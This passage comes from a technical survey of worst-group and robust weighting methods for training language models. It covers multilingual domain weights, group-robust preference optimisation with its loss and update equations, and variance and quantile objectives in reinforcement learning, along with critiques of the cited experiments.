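In multilingual training, a worst-domain objective is meant to help the languages that a model handles worst, but the weights it puts on the languages can change erratically. *CTC-DRO* (2025) trained speech recognition models on several languages with group DRO. The weights jumped between values close to 0 and close to 1, and for long periods one language had nearly all the weight, which left the others almost untrained.

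The paper's remedy smooths the objective that sets the weights. The weights then stayed more even, and Japanese, the worst-performing language in the set, kept one of the two highest weights. Unstable weights can harm the average as well as the worst language. Removing parts of the method raised the worst language's character error rate by up to 171.6% and the average rate by up to 302.9%.

Domain weights can also get stuck near zero. Like DoReMi, DoGE learns the weights with a small proxy model, but it trains the proxy on text drawn according to the current weights. *XDoGE* (2025) found that the weights of some languages soon fell to nearly zero, after which the proxy received almost no text in those languages and the weights could not recover. Setting a minimum weight solved this, and one of the resulting mixtures gave 13% to Galician and 20% to English. DoReMi avoids the problem by drawing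 equally from all domains while it learns the weights.

*GRAPE* (2025) separates the target languages, which the model should learn, from the source languages, which supply the training text. It uses group DRO to put more weight on the target languages where the model performs worst, then adjusts the mixture of source languages to help them. On languages with little text of their own, GRAPE beat equal sampling and DoGE in every case, and the paper reports that it sped up learning by at least 60%, measured by log-perplexity. Turkish kept a high weight throughout, probably because most of the source languages were Indo-European and had little in common with it.

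Bad data are also a danger for any method of this kind. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies worst-case weighting to a model that learns from several teacher models, each in its own domain. Because outliers tend to dominate the worst case, it combines the objective with statistical methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Oren and colleagues had averaged over topics for a similar purpose.

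### People's preferences as domains

After the initial training, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and train the model towards the preferred one. If most of the people come from one group, the model mainly learns that group's preferences. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) measured this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on these pairs of answers without a separate model of people's preferences. During training, the model increasingly favoured the majority's preferred answers. At the start, it ranked the minority's preferred answers below the ones the minority had rejected, and this gap kept growing.

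Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the largest loss among the groups:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\tau$ a constant. The loss falls when training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, but that abbreviation now more often means group relative policy optimization. That is a different method, in which a "group" is a set of several answers to one prompt.

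The weights follow the group DRO update with one change. The algorithm draws groups in proportion to their size $N_g$, and makes up for this by multiplying the loss by $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the size of the whole dataset:

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right).$$

It then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the main experiment, which used survey answers from five countries, this factor was 8.2 for China, with 309 questions, and 3.6 for Japan, with 712. Small groups are sampled less often, but the factor gives each of their examples more weight.

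At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every group has the same loss, $\log2\approx0.69$, even if the model already serves some groups much better than others. The objective's group weights therefore depend on how much each group has improved since then. A group that started far behind can improve as much as the others and still be far behind.

Ramesh and colleagues also name the group in the prompt, for example by asking for the opinion of people in Nigeria. The model can then give a different answer for each country, so the groups need not conflict. As with patient records that identify the group, reweighting can then help only because training in practice does not reach the best possible model.

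The experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy in the worst country than the ordinary version, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries. Ramesh and colleagues present these results as plots, without stating the size of the gain or the average over the countries. They acknowledge that a worst-case objective can lower average performance and suggest a compromise,

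$$(1-\chi)\times\text{average loss}+\chi\times\text{largest loss},$$

but leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. With five countries and $\chi=0.5$, every country would keep a weight of at least 10% and none could exceed 60%.

There are two reasons to doubt that the gain is large. The test set was one tenth of the data, or 31 to 71 questions per country, so a single question changes a country's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points. Ramesh and colleagues also lowered the learning rate according to the worst group's validation loss for their own method, but according to the average loss for the ordinary one. On the image benchmarks, choosing settings by the worst group removed much of ERM's disadvantage, and it might have helped the ordinary method here too.

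The test also treats each country as having one opinion, because the preferred answer is the option most people in the country chose and the rejected answer is another option picked at random. If 55% of Egyptians hold one view and 45% hold the other, the 45% view counts as wrong. So although the method can protect a country that is a minority in the data, it doesn't protect people who hold a minority view within their country.

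In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, weighting examples by group size worked almost as well as the robust method. When one group was harder to learn, robust DPO did clearly better in the worst group. The robust version with the squared loss sometimes overfitted there, and in one set-up it chose worse answers than the non-robust version.

Other researchers have since proposed changes to this approach. *TPO* (2026) argues that group DRO only guards against a new mixture of the same groups, while the prompts and preferences within each group can also change. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tracks which groups stay difficult and limits how much extra weight any of them can get. It suggests using this method in preference training too. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model (a model that scores answers) trained on everyone's preferences, then trains a copy further on the minority's data.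 One model therefore doesn't have to serve both groups, but a developer has to know which group a user belongs to.

### Tails and variances in reinforcement learning

Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train a single language model on mathematics, coding and open-ended tasks. According to *CARE-RL* (2026), existing methods usually train on these domains either jointly, which can create conflicts between them, or one after another, which can damage abilities learned earlier. Neither approach specifically protects the worst-performing domain.

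Research on language models uses quantiles and superquantiles, but mostly not across domains. *RiskPO* (2025) proposes a risk-based objective for tasks with checkable answers, and cites earlier reinforcement learning methods that optimise a quantile or superquantile of the rewards. The tail in those methods consists of individual outcomes, which need not come from the worst domain.

*RVPO* (2026) is the method most similar to V-REx. It penalises the variance between several reward scores for the same answer, so that a high score on one criterion cannot hide a failure on another. In a test on medical questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, results rose and fell irregularly as the penalty weight increased. Some of this variation may be chance, because each setting had only one run, but V-REx was also sensitive to its penalty weight on Colored MNIST.

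None of these works applies a variance penalty or a plain quantile to a language model's losses across text sources, languages or groups of users, though others may have. The closest is the topic-level superquantile from 2019. The experiments with baselines suggest that V-REx would have to compare excess losses here, because with raw losses it would make the model worse on easy domains such as code, as it did for the younger patients.

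The number of domains would be the main difficulty for QRM. With the 22 domains of The Pile, the 0.9-quantile is the third-highest loss, so the two worst domains would not affect the objective. The 288 domains in *LinMix* would give a better estimate of the quantile, but the 28 worst would then have no effect, and a developer would have to check that these were not, for instance, all the medical ones.
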